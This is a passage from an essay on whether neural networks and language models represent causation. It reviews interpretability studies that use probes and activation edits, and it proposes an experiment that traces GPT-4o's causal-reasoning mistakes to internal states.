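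Two positions make the force useful for a simple reason. With no force acting on it, a planet would move in a straight line and cover the same distance again in the next time step. Gravity pulls it away from that line, so

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions has to work out the equation's last term, the acceleration term, which is proportional to the force. But the same equation means that if the activations contain the two positions and the network's prediction, a probe can recover the force along each axis by adding and subtracting them, even if the network doesn't represent force. This shortcut doesn't explain how the probes could also recover the force's overall strength, which isn't a simple sum of positions. A better test would be to edit the state that seems to represent the force and check whether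 the predicted path bends by the right amount.

An intervention would also distinguish the two networks. If something knocked the planet onto a new path, an ellipse fitted mostly to the old positions would give the wrong prediction, but the latest two positions would be enough to work out what happens next. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the law would cope better with unfamiliar situations. On ordinary orbits, however, the network that had learned the law predicted less accurately, because small errors affected it more. So the network that predicts best in familiar conditions need not be the one that has captured the cause, and training that rewards only accurate prediction may favour a network that has not captured it.

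Even the network with the better grasp of the force might resemble the weather map, because it could calculate the force and use the result without representing the force as what makes the planet turn.

### Networks trained on causal systems

More direct evidence comes from networks whose training data are about causal relations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a small transformer on systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some random variation. A simple system of this kind might describe a plant:

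growth = 2 × water + other influences

with growth in centimetres and water in litres. Suppose the plant got one litre and grew 3 centimetres. The other influences must have contributed 1 centimetre, so without the water it would have grown 1 centimetre. In the Murcia example, the probabilities left some counterfactual questions open, but here the equation settles them.

For some systems, the training data included the results of interventions but no counterfactual questions, yet the transformer could still answer counterfactual questions about those systems. Butkus and Kriegeskorte infer that it had learned a procedure for counterfactuals and could combine it with whatever causal structure it had discovered. They also decoded a system's causal structure from the transformer's activations and edited it, which changed the output in predictable ways.

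If such an edit changes the 2 to a 3 in the plant example, the answer to the counterfactual question should change from 1 centimetre to 0. The observed growth is still 3 centimetres, but the litre of water now accounts for all of it, so the plant would not have grown without the water.

This network comes much closer than Othello-GPT to representing causal relations as causal. Its decoded state describes how variables affect one another, not only their values, and the network can answer questions about what would have happened. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that learning to predict may be enough for a network to develop causal models. Their result doesn't refute Pearl's argument about bare observations, because the training data included interventions. We also can't infer that the network has a general concept of causation, because it might only be able to apply its procedure to these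 artificial systems.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, investigated whether transformers learn the patterns of independence that algorithms use to discover causes. They generated sequences of tokens using Markov chains, in which earlier tokens don't help predict the next one once the current one is known. If each sequence comes from one of several chains, earlier tokens can help, because they are evidence about which chain is producing the sequence.

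Some regularities hold even then. For example, the sequences AABA and ABAA must be equally likely, whichever chain produced them, because both start with A and contain one step from A to A, one from A to B and one from B to A. This property is called Markov exchangeability. A network that has learned it will ignore the order of the steps where it makes no difference.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found that transformers learned these properties by learning which outcomes were more likely than others, without estimating the probabilities exactly. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a network that gives them 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 ranks them correctly even though all three numbers are wrong. If networks learn about causes in a similar way, we should expect them to make errors of degree, such as explaining away in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Such errors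 would be compatible with having learned the causal structure.

However, the causal structure in this experiment concerns how tokens depend on earlier tokens. It needn't match the causal structure of what a text is about, since sentences often mention effects before causes. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of the tokens under standard assumptions, but the proof uses the order of the tokens, which isn't a reliable guide to what caused the events in a text.

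*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) has the same limitation. It interprets GPT, the design behind OpenAI's language models, as a set of causal models of how tokens depend on one another, with a different one for each sequence. People also use different causal models for different stories, but they have a concept of causation that applies to all of them, and we would need evidence that the network does too.

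*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) studies time series rather than text. It trains transformers to forecast the next values of several variables, then measures how much each earlier value contributes to the forecast. Under certain assumptions, this reveals which variables affect which others after a delay. But the researcher draws the causal graph from these measurements, which doesn't require the transformer to have a concept of causation.

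Evidence of this kind about large language models is still thin. The clearest results come from small networks and artificial data, and we can't assume that a model trained on ordinary text works the same way. Research on logic suggests one possibility. Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models can develop a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, which other parts of the model can override when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. If a model had a similar mechanism for causes, it might misjudge an implausible causal story even though it could represent the story's structure. That error would be tolerable, and it would closely resemble GPT-4o's mistakes about stories whose causal relations went against its background knowledge.

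### Why a successful probe isn't enough

A probe may find information that the network never uses. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) ran into this problem in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, where they turned parts of Fodor's theory of concepts into tests for image-recognition networks, using simple drawings that differed in layout, shape and type of line. The networks passed tests of whether they responded to the right features, whether they encoded a shape the same way in different drawings, and whether removing one concept left the others intact.

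The last test removed a concept from a network's representation and checked whether the network could still classify drawings when the correct answer depended on that concept. If the network was using the concept, its accuracy should have fallen to chance. The networks failed this test, but the method could remove only information stored in a simple form, so they may have been using another version of the same information. Lovering and Pavlick called this a test of causality, meaning whether a concept affects what the network does. A network could pass it for the concept of a rectangle without having a concept of causation.

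When 150 people also classified the drawings, the most common answer was right only 63% of the time, partly because people had trouble telling clean lines from fuzzy ones. These errors don't show that they had no concept of a line or an oval.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that editing activations doesn't solve every problem either. To find out whether a network follows a particular algorithm, such as "find the common cause, then ignore the correlation it produces", researchers often look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. They test the mapping by running the network on two stories, copying the activations that supposedly represent the common cause from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of these edits that give the predicted result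 measures how well the algorithm fits.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that every possible output has a pattern of activations that produces it. The translation can then use the activations to identify the story, carry out the algorithm itself, and pick a pattern that makes the network give the required answer.

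This also happened in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bread to", where the next word should be "Anna". With a flexible translation, even language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the task, matched an algorithm for it in 100% of the edits. The same method could presumably find the causal graph for Murcia in a network that had never been trained on any text.

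The problem doesn't arise if the translation has to be linear, meaning it can only form weighted sums of the activations. But some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways, and a linear translation may miss it. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, though they did find that a simpler translation could work when the network had trained longer. It would therefore help to try the same translation method on an untrained copy of the network and count only the trained network's improvement over it.

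### What to call a state

Even if researchers find a state with a simple probe, and editing it changes the network's answers, they still have to decide what the state represents. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars. Part of the network responded to the areas of the pictures that showed aeroplanes, so researchers said it had learned the concept of an aeroplane. But that part might have been responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. The pictures fit both descriptions, and a method that chooses from a fixed list of labels can't find a description that isn't on the list.

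Causation is even harder to pick out by example than an aeroplane. A probe trained to tell sentences about causes from sentences about mere correlations may instead learn to detect the word "because", a strong correlation, or the order in which events are mentioned. The choice of labels also matters in simpler cases. Vafa and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues' Othello probes gave different results depending on whether the labels for the board took account of whose turn it was.

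Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial data. For causation, researchers could write stories in which causal direction, order of mention and strength of correlation vary independently. A probe that still identified the causal direction correctly would have passed a much stricter test, though it could be tracking something else that the researchers didn't vary.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets conditions for representing a concept that are much like the information and use conditions, and finds little evidence that single units meet them for human concepts. But a concept may be spread over many units, so failing to find a "causation neuron" would be very weak evidence that a network lacks a concept of causation.

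Freiesleben also denies that current networks represent the causal mechanisms behind their data, because the networks use effects and accidental correlations as readily as causes. This argument is less convincing for networks whose data include the results of interventions, like Butkus and Kriegeskorte's.

### The experiment still missing

The edits to Othello-GPT made it act as if the board were different, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte's edits changed the causal structure their network relied on. But none of these experiments starts with a causal mistake and traces it to a false representation. To tell whether an ordinary language model misrepresents causes, researchers would have to apply the diagnostic for misrepresentation to mistakes the model makes on its own.

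The stories told backwards, which often misled GPT-4o, would be a good place to start. Researchers would need a model whose activations they could read and edit, and a probe for causal direction trained on stories told in both orders.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The probe reads the wrong causal direction in 150 of those, but in only 40 of the 800 the model gets right. That would suggest most of the mistakes come from a false representation. The researchers would then correct the internal state in the 150 cases and see how many answers became right. For comparison, they would also make equally large edits unrelated to causal direction. Reversing the state in stories the model had understood should produce the original kind of mistake.

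In the other 50 cases, the model would have misused a correct state, and researchers could look for the fault in a later layer.

The researchers should also check whether an edit found using stories about smoking corrects answers about other subjects. If it doesn't, they have probably found knowledge about smoking rather than a general representation of what causes what.
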